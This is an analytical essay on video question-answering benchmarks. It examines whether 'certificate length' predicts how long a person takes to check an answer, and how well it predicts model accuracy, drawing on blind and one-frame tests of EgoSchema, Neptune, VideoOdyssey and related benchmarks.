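A model answers correctly if it picks the marked option for any reason, which is all accuracy measures. It guesses well if it is right for reasons unrelated to the particular video. For example, people who volunteer to film their home life probably don't often record a "profound sense of conflict and tension", so a model can discount that option without looking. Its answer is justified if what it has seen is enough to rule out the other options. Certificate length is how much of the video a justified answer requires, but the model-based certificate records the first correct answer.

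Gemini 1.5 Pro's own responses show the difference. When it received one frame of a Neptune video and no options, it usually replied that the frame didn't contain the information. When it received options as well, it committed to one of them. Here are its results on the full benchmark, without the speech transcript:

| Input | Multiple-choice accuracy | Open-ended score |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 51.5% | 12.1% |
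| Centre frame | 55.6% | 14.1% |
| 8 frames | 63.8% | 18.7% |
| 150 frames | 69.3% | 25.8% |

A second language model scores open-ended answers by judging whether they match the reference answer. With answer options, the model's margin over chance with one frame was 72% of its margin with 150 frames. Without options, its one-frame score was only 55% of its 150-frame score. Part of this difference comes from the model declining to guess, but those cases support the same point, because the model declines when it lacks enough evidence.

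The open-ended score is above zero without video because general knowledge is enough to answer some of the questions. One question is how behavioural training helps when keepers X-ray elephants' feet. Most people could guess the reference answer, which is that the elephants take part willingly and this makes the process less stressful.

A stricter model-based certificate could require the model's confidence to stay close to its level on the full video, as Wijayasingha does for sets of frames. It could also add the option "this clip does not show enough to tell". Neither change would fully solve the problem, since the wording can make a model confident, but both seem closer to what a verifier does than stopping at the first correct answer.

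### How scores change with more frames

*Neptune* compares Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on EgoSchema and the Neptune benchmark at 1, 16 and 150 frames. Accuracy on EgoSchema stopped improving after 16 frames, while accuracy on Neptune kept rising up to 150. With one frame, the model scored 54.3% on EgoSchema, where chance is 20%, and 42.3% on Neptune. *Neptune* concludes that EgoSchema has a stronger bias towards single frames.

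This conclusion seems doubtful because the model saw only the first frame of each video. As the team points out, the first frame of an online video is often blank or shows a title. EgoSchema's clips come from longer recordings, so their first frames are more likely to show ordinary activity. When given the centre frame instead, the model scored 55.6% on Neptune, about the same as it scored on EgoSchema with the first frame.

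With only the first frame of a Neptune video, the model scored below the 51.5% it scored without any video. This is a problem for the idea of a "least" amount of video. A person who is convinced by a set of clips should normally stay convinced when she sees more, but a model may get a question right with one frame and wrong with three. The procedure would stop at one frame without testing three.

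The figure of 150 frames is also uncertain, because a second test in the appendix, using six frame counts, found that the same model levelled off on Neptune at around 50. The smaller VideoLLaMA2 levelled off at 8. MiniCPM-V and LLaVA-OneVision were still improving at 50 and 100 frames, the most the team could fit into them. The curve therefore depends on both the model and the benchmark, and a flat curve may only mean that the model can't use more frames.

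Newer models can use more frames. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 115 multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5. On 18 of the 30 benchmarks whose videos average at least five minutes, accuracy rose by at least 5 percentage points when the model received more than the basic 32 frames, and on 9 it was still rising at 600 frames.

In a separate test of up to 1,024 frames, scores kept improving beyond 512 frames on only two benchmarks, TimeScope and LongTimeScope. These two probably don't require the most viewing, because a model can need many frames just to find a short piece of evidence in a long video. For example, two TimeScope questions ask what a girl does after she gets a cup of coffee, with identical wording, options and answer, but one is about a 3-minute video and the other about an hour-long one. If the same scene is in both videos,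 the certificate is the same length in each, but the longer video needs 20 times as many evenly spaced frames to cover the scene equally well.

### Blind and one-frame tests with current models

Gemini 1.5 Pro is now two years old, so its results are best treated as history. Song and colleagues repeated the blind and one-frame tests with about 300 questions from most benchmarks. Their blind prompt told the models to "guess the most likely answer" from the question and options. The table shows six of the benchmarks, including HourVideo, which has videos of around an hour:

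| Benchmark | Chance | No video | One frame | Change from no video to 32 frames (one model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 20% | 56.7% | 62.7% | +37 points |
| Neptune | 20% | 72.2% | 70.6% | not reported |
| Video-MME | 25% | 56.7% | 56.7% | +19 points |
| LVBench | 25% | 37.3% | 38.3% | +16 points |
| HourVideo | 20% | 22.7% | 20.3% | −2 points |
| VideoOdyssey | 25% | 44.7% | 45.3% | −10 points |

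The last column comes from a separate test in which the same model answered each question both ways. On 282 EgoSchema questions, it was right only with the video 120 times and right only without it 15 times. (The columns can't simply be added up, because the tables don't name the model behind each score.)

Seeing one frame instead of no video raises the score on EgoSchema by 6 points but makes no clear difference on the other five benchmarks, given a sampling error of about 5 points. Models that seemed to succeed from a single frame in 2024 may therefore have mostly been answering from the question and options alone. For many of the questions behind the figure of 1.6 frames, the true minimum was probably zero.

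VideoOdyssey's questions may still need video, despite the drop. With 32 frames spread over 109 minutes, the model gets one every 3.4 minutes and will miss most short events. A model that sees 32 irrelevant frames may do worse than one that relies on the wording, much as Gemini 1.5 Pro did with blank opening frames. The drop also doesn't occur in every setup, since VideoOdyssey is at 50.0% in a second set of 32-frame scores. In a three-minute EgoSchema clip, 32 frames are less than 6 seconds apart, which helps explain the large gain there.

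Models often do well even when they see only a short, unbroken part of the video. Song and colleagues tested this on 51 benchmarks that had passed the blind, one-frame and caption tests. With one tenth of the video, models kept a median of 78% of their full-video accuracy. A model that scored 70% with the full video, on a benchmark where chance is 25%, would then score about 55% and keep about two thirds of its margin over chance.

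### What the blind scores say about the options

Blind accuracy on EgoSchema varies a lot between models. The two 32-frame scores are 77.0% and 78.3%, so a model that gained 37 points from the video must have scored about 40% blind. The 56.7% in the table must therefore come from a different model. Piercy and colleagues found a blind score of 47.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. All three blind scores are far above chance, despite the EgoSchema team's blind filter.

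Mangalam and colleagues also gave a language model the narration and the options without the question, and it scored about 20%, which is chance with five options. This suggests that all five options fit the clip reasonably well, so a model can't rule any out just for mentioning the wrong objects or people. But the test would not reveal clues that help only in combination with the question, and a 2023 model may have missed patterns that newer models can detect.

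Such patterns can be hard for people to spot. In one test, Song and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 only the answer options for 300 questions from ExAct, a benchmark about expert feedback on physical skills, and it picked the correct option for 240 of them. In one of these questions, about a basketball shot, the correct option is the only one that uses "participant" instead of "player" and the only one that doesn't explain its advice. Someone checking whether each option is true would have little reason to notice these differences.

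Neptune also shows how quickly a blind filter becomes outdated. Neptune used Gemini 1.0 Pro to remove questions that the model could answer without the video in at least two of three attempts. It repeated the filtering after people corrected the questions, because their corrections had reintroduced some that needed no video. Gemini 1.5 Pro still scored 51.5% blind, and the newer audit reports a blind score of 72.2%. In 2024, Neptune appeared to need more video than EgoSchema, but current models can guess its answers more easily.

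Newer benchmarks are not generally better at requiring the video. Song and colleagues say that a benchmark "breaks" when a model with restricted input scores within 5 points of a reference model that has the video. When the model gets no images at all, 19% of benchmarks released up to 2024 break, compared with 34% of those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suspect that the increase is partly due to questions written by language models.

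Questions about first-person video can be hard to guess without watching it, though. *Ego-EXTRA* (2025), a benchmark built on videos of experts assisting trainees, tested five language models without video. Their average was close to the chance level of 20%, and the best, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 26.7%. People scored 89.7%. Stronger models may guess better, since Llama 3.1 is much weaker than the models in the newer audit, and EgoSchema and Neptune also seemed harder to guess when only older models had been tested on them.

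### Whether such a benchmark still tests long viewing

Someone could reasonably object that if a model can get most of its score from one frame, the benchmark doesn't test long viewing, whatever its certificates say. Song and colleagues take a similar position and argue that a score is evidence of a capability only to the extent that it exceeds the best shortcut. If $s$ is the model's score, $c$ is chance and $\varepsilon$ is the largest margin over chance that any shortcut achieves, what remains is

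$$s - c - \varepsilon$$

On EgoSchema, the score with 32 frames, $s$, is 77.0% or 78.3%. The one-frame score is 62.7%, so $\varepsilon$, its margin over chance, is 42.7 points. The 32-frame score is 14 to 16 points higher. A model that sees at most one frame can therefore achieve roughly three quarters of the 32-frame margin over chance.

Song and colleagues also count captions as a shortcut. A model that read separate descriptions of the 32 frames scored 71.0% on EgoSchema, which would leave only 6 or 7 points. This seems like weaker evidence against the benchmark. The captions cover all three minutes, so the score shows that a model doesn't need to see continuous motion, but not that it can ignore most of the clip. The score is also unsurprising, since language models wrote EgoSchema's questions from a text narration.

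The objection is right that a high score on EgoSchema is now only modest evidence that a model can follow three minutes of video, even though the benchmark's median certificate is long. But the one-frame results don't make the certificates wrong, because a person still has to watch enough of the clip to confirm the model's answer.

A benchmark for long viewing therefore needs questions whose answers take people a lot of video to verify and that models answer badly when they get only a little. Song and colleagues show that the second requirement can be met. They filtered about half a million existing questions with blind, one-frame and similar tests and kept 840 of the hardest. On these, Claude Opus 5 scored 56.8% with up to 512 frames and 21.3% with none, so it clearly used the video. As with EgoSchema and Neptune, a future model may be able to answer from clues that the filters missed.

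Questions that pass these filters don't necessarily have long certificates. One of the 840 questions uses a reversed video of a butterfly emerging from its chrysalis and asks what transformation is taking place. Claude Opus 5 and nine open models all chose the answer for the normal direction when they received a fixed set of frames. A person could probably verify the correct answer from two glimpses if she knew which came first.

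## Whether certificate length predicts the cost of human checking

To check a claim about a video, a verifier has to find the relevant clips, then watch and judge them. Certificate length describes only the watching. It can still be a good guide to the total time if watching takes up most of that time, but often watching takes up less.

### A simple model of the time

Let $S$ be the search cost, $L$ the certificate length and $n$ the number of times the verifier watches the clips. Let $v$ be the playback speed (2 for double speed) and $J$ the time she takes to read the claim and reach a judgment. The total time is then

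$$t = S + \frac{nL}{v} + J$$

The last two terms are the checking cost. For hard questions, $n$ may well be more than 1. *Neptune*, for example, notes that people sometimes have to rewatch key parts of a video before they can answer.

This example uses invented numbers. A video lasts 60 minutes, and the certificate for a claim about one event is a single 40-second clip. The verifier watches the clip once at normal speed and takes 30 seconds to read and judge the claim. She can jump to the clip in 5 seconds if she has a time stamp. Otherwise she watches the video from the beginning until the clip starts, which takes 29 minutes and 40 seconds on average if the clip is equally likely to be anywhere in the video. The last row of the table is for a claim about how often something happens in the hour.

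| Task | Search | Watching | Reading and judging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One event, with a time stamp | 5 s | 40 s | 30 s | 1 min 15 s |
| One event, watching from the start | 29 min 40 s | 40 s | 30 s | 30 min 50 s |
| An exact count | none | 60 min | 30 s | 60 min 30 s |

EgoSchema's annotators earned five dollars an hour. At that rate, the three checks would cost about $0.10, $2.57 and $5.04.

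If the certificate were 80 seconds long instead of 40, the check with a time stamp would take 53% longer, but the check without one would take only 1% longer. Certificate length is therefore a useful predictor of checking time when there is a time stamp and nearly useless when there isn't. It works best for the count, where watching the certificate takes up almost all of the checking time. Time stamps for the counted events wouldn't save much time, because the checker would still have to look for events that the list could have missed.

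The average of about 30 minutes applies only if the claim is true. If the event never happens, the verifier has to watch the whole hour to rule it out. If four out of five such claims are true, the average search takes about 36 minutes.

### Longer events are easier to find

Most people would skip through the video looking for the event rather than watch from the beginning. If the event lasts 40 seconds and a viewer can recognise it from any moment, she can look at one moment in every 40 seconds of video and be sure to find it. Covering the whole hour takes 90 looks, and on average she would find the event after 45. If each look takes 2 seconds, the average search takes a minute and a half.

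A shorter event requires looks that are closer together, and therefore more of them:

| Length of the event | Average search | Total with one viewing and 30 seconds to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 12 min | 12 min 35 s |
| 40 seconds | 1 min 30 s | 2 min 40 s |
| 60 seconds | 1 min | 2 min 30 s |
| 5 minutes | 12 s | 5 min 42 s |

For a video of $T$ seconds and looks of $g$ seconds each, the average total is about

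$$\frac{gT}{2L} + L + J$$

The total time is smallest when $L = \sqrt{gT/2}$, which is 60 seconds here. Below that, a longer certificate makes the check faster because the event is so much easier to find, but above it the extra viewing time matters more. So even if every certificate is a single clip, certificate length may have no simple relationship to the total time.

The example makes the viewer's task easier by assuming that she knows roughly how long the event lasts and can recognise it from a glimpse. She would need longer looks if the action resembled another one in a still image. It is also hard to calculate how much searching a viewer must do from certificate length, since the bound from decision trees fails once she relies on meta-rules.

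### EgoSchema's human tests

Mangalam and colleagues tested how well people answer EgoSchema's questions under different conditions. The ten people tested worked for the same data-labelling company as the annotators who had curated the questions, but were a separate team.

| Condition | Accuracy | Approximate number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 minute per question | 67.0% | 100 |
| Less than 3 minutes per question | 68.0% | 100 |
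| One frame per second, no time limit | 67.2% | 100 |
| No restrictions | 75.0% | 180 |
| Watch first, then read the question, with no rewatching | 76.2% | 100 |

(The numbers of questions follow from the five or nine hours of video behind each figure. They can't be exact, at least if one person answered each question, because 67.2% of 100 is not a whole number.)

The time limits included reading the question. The sample question about the primary activity in the apartment has 94 words, including its options. At 240 words a minute, reading it would take about 24 seconds, which leaves 36 seconds of a one-minute limit for the video. People therefore got two thirds of the answers right in much less time than the typical certificate length of about 100 seconds.

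To see how large the mismatch is, assume that a person has to watch the whole certificate to know the answer. Also assume that she finds the clips instantly, that she is right 75% of the time if she can finish watching and that she guesses at random if she can't. If certificate lengths are spread evenly between 30 and 180 seconds, which fits the reported median well, her accuracy would be as follows:

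| Time limit | Predicted at normal speed | Predicted at double speed | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 22% | 35% | 67.0% |
| 3 minutes | 66% | 75% | 68.0% |
| None | 75% | 75% | 75.0% |

The prediction for three minutes is about right. The prediction for one minute is wrong by 45 percentage points at normal speed and 32 at double speed, far more than sampling error could explain. (The standard error of the observed figure is about 5 points.)

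Sampling error does matter for the 8-point gap between one minute and no limit. The gap's standard error is about 5.7 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from a 3-point loss to a 19-point gain for people without a limit. The time limit may have lowered accuracy a lot or hardly at all. Mangalam and colleagues describe the 1-point difference between one and three minutes as a slight increase, but with about 100 questions in each condition, the true difference could be more than 10 points in either direction.

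### Why one minute was nearly enough

One likely reason is that people skipped through the clips. In a clip like the one with the guitar, a few glimpses show nearly as much as the whole performance. The test with one frame per second supports this, because people saw only a thirtieth of the frames and still scored 67.2%, so they evidently didn't need most of the fine detail of the movement. But that test had no time limit and the clip still took three minutes to play, so the result doesn't show that people could have watched the same frames in a few seconds.

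The answer options also help, because a person who can rule out three of the five and guesses between the other two will be right half the time. If everyone who ran out of time in the one-minute test could do this, the predicted accuracy at normal speed would rise from 22% to 51%. This seems plausible for questions like the one about the apartment.

People may also have used the wording of the options, as models do. None of the five tests measured how well people answer EgoSchema's questions without any video, so it is hard to say how much this helped. In VideoOdyssey's audio-visual part, people scored 32.4% with only the pictures and 33.3% with only the sound, not far above the 25% expected by chance. The wording therefore helped them little, but filters had already removed any question that a model could answer from the pictures or the sound alone.

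A third possibility is that the published certificates are too long. *TVQA+* (2019), a dataset of questions about television clips, examined 150 questions from an older dataset, TVQA, and found that about 8.7% had an evidence span at least 5 seconds longer than necessary. Crowd workers then shortened every span of more than 10 seconds as far as they could while keeping all the information mentioned in the question and answer. The average span fell from 14.41 seconds to 7.2.

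That is a bigger fall than the first check suggests. If the averages cover all the questions, the 8.7% would need to have had at least 30 unnecessary seconds each to account for it. The workers probably judged what was necessary more strictly than the first checkers did, perhaps because they had instructions to cut.

If EgoSchema's certificates were also twice as long as necessary, the median length needed would be 50 seconds, still more than the 36 seconds available, so overlong certificates can't be the whole explanation. Combined with double-speed playback, though, they would raise the prediction for the one-minute test to 62%, which is within sampling error of the observed 67%. Several moderate effects could therefore account for the result, and the tests can't separate them.

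But people in the one-minute test also didn't have to be convinced. Their instructions told them to guess from intuition and move on if they didn't have the answer. Their good scores show that certificate length is a poor guide to how long people take to *answer* a multiple-choice question, but, as with the models that answered from a single frame, they don't show that the certificates are wrong.

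Accuracy of 67% may be too low for someone deciding whether to rely on a model's answer, since it means disagreeing with the marked answer on a third of the questions. Even without restrictions, people disagreed with the marked answer on a quarter. Some of those disagreements could be due to mislabelled questions, which Mangalam and colleagues say the benchmark probably still contains.

### How long Neptune's raters took

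*Neptune* reports how long people spent on its questions, which most benchmark papers discussed here do not. A language model wrote the questions, and human raters then spent an average of 10.32 minutes discarding or correcting each one. Writing a question from scratch took raters 19.03 minutes, based on 270 questions for 193 of the videos. The benchmark's videos average 2.5 minutes, so checking a question took about four times as long as watching a typical video.

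Most of that time must have gone on other tasks or on rewatching. A rater first judged the question on four criteria and noted whether it required the pictures, the sound or both. The rater then accepted or corrected the answer, confirmed that the six distractors proposed by the model were wrong, and picked the four hardest, writing new ones if fewer than four were suitable. A second rater reviewed the result, and two more people then repeated the whole process, so four people checked each question.

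It isn't clear whether the 10.32 minutes are the time per question reviewed or per question kept. Raters rejected 65% of the questions, so if the figure is per question reviewed, each question kept would have taken about 29 minutes, and writing them all by hand would have been faster. *Neptune* presents the figure as a saving of almost half, so it is probably per question kept. In that case, raters spent about 3.6 minutes on each question they reviewed. It is also unclear whether the figures are for one rater or for all four together.

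Either way, this is the time for checking a benchmark question, which takes more work than checking a single claim. A person who only wants to know whether a model's answer is right can ignore most of the distractors, so 10.32 minutes is probably an overestimate for ordinary checking. It does show that $J$ can be large. With a short video, a verifier might spend most of her time reading and thinking, and a certificate of 20 seconds would then take almost as long to check as one of 60 seconds.

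VES-Bench annotators spent about twice the video's length on each question, compared with four times for Neptune. The tasks were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is what one would expect if much of the work doesn't depend on the video.

### Human accuracy on longer spans

Checking can also take more work because people make more mistakes. In the visual part of VideoOdyssey, human accuracy was 90.7% for questions with a continuous certificate length under half a minute. It fell with each longer range, to 74.5% for lengths over an hour. In the audio-visual part, it fell from about 83% to 71.1%.

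The drop in the visual part is about four standard errors, assuming one answer per question, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop in the audio-visual part is about two standard errors, because only 72 questions in that part need more than an hour.

He and colleagues warn against concluding that longer spans alone lower accuracy. They point out that difficulty also depends on the type of reasoning, the distractors and the kind of audio, and that questions with equally long spans can differ a lot. Their own figures for different types of question support the warning:

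| Type of question (visual part) | Average continuous certificate length | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal ordering | 32.3 minutes | 90.8% |
| Counting | 31.4 minutes | 74.3% |
| Object reasoning | 26.3 minutes | 83.6% |
| Temporal grounding | 17.1 minutes | 96.4% |
| Intentional reasoning | 5.9 minutes | 80.9% |
| Captioning | 1.3 minutes | 93.9% |

Ordering and counting questions need about the same amount of video, but people scored 16.5 points higher on ordering. They also scored higher on ordering than on questions about a character's intentions, which need less than a fifth as much video. The correlation between average length and human accuracy is about −0.24 across all 14 types, but about +0.11 when counting is excluded. Many of the questions with long spans are counting questions, which could explain a good part of the decline in accuracy, although length might still matter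 within each type.

Counting would be worse because a viewer who looks away for a few seconds can miss one customer and get the count wrong. Somebody putting four students in order of their last appearance can miss most of what the students do and still get the order right.

When people are less accurate, a reliable answer requires more checks. If three people check a claim independently and each is right 74.5% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. It would take seven people to do better than one person does on the shortest questions. With certificates of over an hour, those seven people would watch at least seven hours of video in total, compared with less than half a minute for one person on the shortest questions. The gain would likely be smaller in practice, because people would tend to make mistakes on the same hard questions.

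One piece of evidence against this is that reviewers corrected answers at a similar rate during quality control, whatever the length of the span. In the visual part, they corrected 2.1% of the answers for both the shortest and longest spans, and 1.0% to 2.6% for those in between. This suggests that the question writers didn't make more mistakes on long spans. But they may have made more that the reviewers missed, which would be unsurprising if reviewers also find these questions harder. For the longest spans, the rate represents only about three corrections, too few to settle the matter.

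### How people search, and how much tools help

The model above uses one number for search, but people search in different ways. *VideoTrail* (2026), a paper about a tool for exploring videos, asked 16 regular YouTube viewers how they usually find information in a video. Eight said they drag the slider along the timeline. Six jump to time stamps in the description or comments, five change the playback speed or fast-forward, and five watch the full video. Some gave more than one answer, and four also used YouTube's graph of the most replayed moments.

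For the people who watch everything, the time a check takes depends on the length of the video and hardly at all on the certificate. For the six who look for time stamps, it depends on whether somebody has provided any. The sample was only 16 people aged 18 to 30, recruited through Harvard mailing lists, and they were describing ordinary viewing. A professional reviewer may well search more systematically. None of the 16 had used a language model to navigate a video, so they had no experience with time stamps supplied with a model's answer.

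Some experimental evidence suggests that a better view of the material can save a lot of time. *VideoDiff* (2025) tested a tool that lines up alternative edits of a video so that users can compare their timelines and transcripts. Participants answered questions such as which version has the most extra footage of food. They took 38 seconds per question with the tool and 74 seconds without it. They were significantly faster with the tool on the five questions that required checking several parts of a video.

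The true time saving may have been larger, because each question had a three-minute limit, which probably shortened the times recorded without the tool. Without it, eight participants failed to find at least one correct answer in time. Five gave a rough guess after watching the first few videos, and one of them said, "I'll just have to guess as I cannot watch all these videos."

Three participants dragged the slider to look for an object and missed it because it appeared only briefly. Searching by glimpses is most prone to this error when certificates are short. A viewer who misses a two-second appearance doesn't know she missed it, so if she is checking whether the object ever appears, she may reject a true claim after a quick search that seemed successful.

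*VideoDiff* is about comparing edits, so its figures don't measure how much time a cited clip saves when someone checks a model's answer. The questions were the same with and without the tool, so it is still a good example of how a different interface can halve the time a question takes. Part of the saving may have come from reading transcripts instead of watching, which certificate length doesn't cover.

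Navigation tools don't always save time, however. *Watch Less and Uncover More* (2022) tested one that helps people find topics across a set of videos. Participants spent significantly more time choosing and exploring videos with the tool. They finished the task sooner and watched less, but not significantly so. A tool can therefore replace some viewing with time spent reading keywords and deciding what to open, and that time still counts towards $S$.

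If a model supplies the time stamps and the verifier doesn't trust its selection, she also has to search at least part of the video herself, since real clips can support a false claim. The 75-second check in the first table is for a verifier who only wants to know what happens in the cited clip.

For claims that need the whole video, playback speed may matter as much as search. Watching an hour at double speed saves 30 minutes on the exact count in the first table, but only 20 seconds on the 40-second certificate with a time stamp. Whether faster playback is worthwhile depends on how many events people miss at that speed. It saves the most time on counting, but it is also riskiest there because a single missed event makes the count wrong.

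### Several claims about one video

So far, each claim has had its own check. People who check a summary or a long answer often have many claims about the same video, and the certificates may overlap. If the claims have certificate lengths $L_1$ to $L_k$ and the video lasts $T$ seconds, the footage required to confirm them all is at most

$$\min(T,\; L_1 + L_2 + \dots + L_k)$$

In VideoOdyssey, the marked windows for the visual questions add up to about 430 hours, but the 100 videos last only about 182 hours in total. Someone checking all the questions would save time by watching every video once from beginning to end, which takes 6.7 minutes per question instead of 16.

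Checking one more claim can then take almost no extra work, even if its certificate is an hour long. If a verifier is already watching a whole shift at a café to count the oat milk lattes, she can count the cappuccinos too. She would need to know both claims before she starts, or take good notes.

People can sometimes answer well without knowing the question before they watch. In EgoSchema's last condition, people watched the clip, then read the question and couldn't go back to the clip. They scored 76.2%, slightly above the 75.0% for people with no restrictions. Mangalam and colleagues suggest that people may watch more closely when they aren't reading at the same time, but a gap of 1.2 points is well within sampling error. The clips were only three minutes long, though, and probably few people could watch a 109-minute video and then say from memory how many lattes were sold in the first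 hour.

### Measuring it directly

To test the model properly, researchers would need the checking time and certificate length for the same questions. EgoSchema's tests give accuracy under two time limits, but not how long people took on each question. *Neptune* gives two average times but doesn't break them down by how much video a question requires. He and colleagues have a certificate length for every question but list the lack of recorded answer times as a limitation. They add that such times could show how the way people jump through a video relates to continuous certificate length.

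VideoOdyssey would be a good place to start, since certificate lengths already exist for 1,618 visual questions. Half of the verifiers, chosen at random, could receive time stamps, while the rest search for themselves. If the model is right, each extra second of certificate should add about one second to the check for verifiers who have time stamps and watch once at normal speed. For verifiers without time stamps, each extra second should add less when the question is about a single event, and might even shorten the check when the event is very short.

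The certificate lengths would have to be the summed lengths of the separate clips, but VideoOdyssey provides unbroken windows. When a question depends on two short clips far apart, the recorded length includes the gap between them, so a verifier who used time stamps to skip the gap would look extraordinarily fast.

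## Certificate length and the accuracy of video models

If a model checks claims about a video in place of a person, it would help to know in advance which claims it will get wrong. So far, certificate length looks like a poor guide to this. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model that He and colleagues tested, answered 56.3% of VideoOdyssey's visual questions correctly, compared with 84.4% for people. Its accuracy was only about 4 points lower on questions that need more than an hour of viewing than on those that need less than 30 seconds. (This is indirect evidence about checking, because the models had to pick an answer and not judge a stated one.)

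### Accuracy at five levels

The levels are ranges of continuous certificate length, i.e., how long a person must watch without a break. Here are the three highest-ranked models on the VideoOdyssey leaderboard and a large open-weight model, each with 128 frames per video:

| Continuous certificate length | Questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Seed 2.0 Pro | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
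| Under 30 seconds | 539 | 56.2% | 47.1% | 47.5% | 41.0% |
| 30 seconds to 3 minutes | 382 | 61.3% | 49.5% | 52.1% | 42.7% |
| 3 to 15 minutes | 288 | 54.5% | 53.8% | 54.5% | 43.1% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 272 | 53.3% | 54.4% | 48.2% | 39.0% |
| Over an hour | 137 | 52.6% | 50.4% | 44.5% | 31.4% |

He and colleagues report that most of their 18 models did best below 3 minutes and then got much worse. This fits Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the other three models in the table peaked later, and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved until the last level.

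Many of these differences are small compared with the sampling error, which is about 2 points for the first level and 4 for the last. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise of 7 points is about two standard errors, and its final drop is less than one. The clearest decline, Qwen3-VL's fall from 41.0% at the shortest level to 31.4% at the longest, is still only about two standard errors.

The pattern also depends on the number of frames. With 64 frames instead of 128, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy peaked at 3 to 15 minutes and then declined. On the audio-visual questions, the longest level was Qwen3-Omni-30B's best with 64 frames (38.9%) and its worst with 32 (27.8%). Only 72 audio-visual questions need more than an hour, so those two scores differ by eight questions.

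Guessing also makes the scores at each level harder to interpret. In the audit by Song and colleagues, a newer model got 44.7% on VideoOdyssey without video, close to what Gemini 2.5 Pro scored on the shortest level when given 128 frames. If models can guess more answers from the wording at some levels than at others, the scores will differ for reasons unrelated to watching the video.

People's accuracy fell from 90.7% on the level with the shortest certificates to 74.5% on the level with the longest, a steeper drop than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The model was furthest behind people on the shortest level, where a person can check the questions fastest. It trailed by about 34 points there and by about 22 on the longest level.

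### Why short evidence is hard for a model

The likely reason is that evenly spaced frames often miss short events. With $N$ frames of a video that lasts $T$ seconds, the average number that fall inside a stretch of $W$ seconds is

$$\frac{NW}{T}$$

If a model is given 128 evenly spaced frames from a 109-minute video, about 0.3 frames on average fall within a 15-second certificate, 11 within a 9-minute one and 94 within an 80-minute one. Sampled frames are thus much more likely to fall within a longer certificate, but the model has to connect more of what they show. These opposing effects would explain why accuracy often peaks at intermediate certificate lengths.

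The same certificate is also easier to miss in a longer video. In Hugging Face's *TimeScope*, which inserts short clips into videos of different lengths, accuracy falls as the videos get longer. The software developer Simon Willison describes a chart of the 2025 results in which Gemini 2.5 Pro stays near 100% up to about 20 minutes and drops to 65% at eight hours. For a model that samples frames evenly, the certificate's share of the video probably predicts missed evidence better than the certificate's length does.

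### Giving the model the right stretch of video

He and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the marked window alone, so that it didn't have to search the rest of the video. They gave it one frame per second if the window was shorter than 128 seconds, and otherwise 128 frames spread over the window.

This changes two things at once, because the model no longer has irrelevant footage and also gets far more frames of the relevant part. They therefore ran a second version that kept the spacing from the full video. Here are Gemini 2.5 Pro's results:

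| Continuous certificate length | Full video | Window, denser frames | Window, original spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 seconds | 47.1% | 67.9% | 50.1% |
| 30 seconds to 3 minutes | 49.5% | 72.3% | 55.2% |
| 3 to 15 minutes | 53.8% | 56.9% | 59.1% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 54.4% | 38.6% | 54.0% |
| Over an hour | 50.4% | 40.9% | 48.2% |

Accuracy at the shortest level rose by 21 points with denser frames, which He and colleagues interpreted as confirming a severe search problem. But it rose by only 3 points with the original frame spacing. The difference was slightly larger for Qwen3-VL, whose accuracy rose by 20 points with denser frames and 1 point with the original spacing.

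In a video of average length, a model given only a window under 30 seconds, at the original spacing, gets exactly one frame. When it receives the full video, it gets at most one frame from that window, and often none. Guaranteeing one frame and removing the other 127 barely helped. So the main problem for these two models seems to be that they receive too few frames of the event, not that they miss it among irrelevant ones.

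A model could still fix this by searching, if it can return to a promising moment and look at more frames. A time stamp lets a person do the same, so the version with denser frames is closer to a human check.

On the audio-visual questions, by contrast, Gemini 3 Flash kept almost all of its gain at the shortest level. Its accuracy rose from 44.7% on the full video to 68.9% with denser frames and 67.6% with the original spacing. Sound may explain this. *LEAP* (Lin, Lao and colleagues, 2026), a paper about searching long recordings, notes that the benchmark's code cuts the audio into 64 ten-second slices. A model therefore receives about 11 minutes of sound from any recording, or a tenth of an average one. The matched spacing applies only to frames, so a model given a short window presumably received all of its sound.

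Even when given the right window and denser frames, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 23 points below people at the shortest level. One frame per second may be too few to capture a quick movement, but He and colleagues are probably right that part of the problem is perceiving fine detail.

Beyond 15 minutes, the window often didn't help. At the longest level, this is partly because a window of more than an hour covers over half of an average video, so removing the rest changes little. This doesn't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 16 points between 15 minutes and an hour.

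He and colleagues attribute such losses to overload from dense information. This seems doubtful as a general explanation, because 128 frames from a 30-minute window is only one every 14 seconds, and Qwen3-VL gained 9.5 points at the same level. Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss is too large to be chance, but it may have more to do with that model than with long certificates.

### Search agents

A search agent looks through a video in several steps, choosing where to look next. He and colleagues tested the agent Deep Video Discovery, which uses one model to write captions, a second to reason about where the evidence could be and a third to inspect frames. With GPT-5.2 as the third model, it scored 52.7%, compared with 50.7% for GPT-5.2 alone.

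They conclude that such agents help with short spans and hurt with longer ones. The test had only 150 questions about 11 videos, though, and converting the percentages back into questions shows how little there is to go on:

| Continuous certificate length | Questions | GPT-5.2 alone | With the search agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 seconds | 48 | 27 correct | 31 correct |
| 30 seconds to 3 minutes | 37 | 18 correct | 19 correct |
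| 3 to 15 minutes | 25 | 14 correct | 12 correct |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 20 | 10 correct | 9 correct |
| Over an hour | 20 | 7 correct | 8 correct |

The loss between 3 minutes and an hour is three questions. The contrast was larger with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, where the agent got 9 more questions right below 3 minutes and 8 fewer between 3 minutes and an hour. It is plausible that the agent helps in the shorter range and hurts in the longer one, but this test is too small to establish that.

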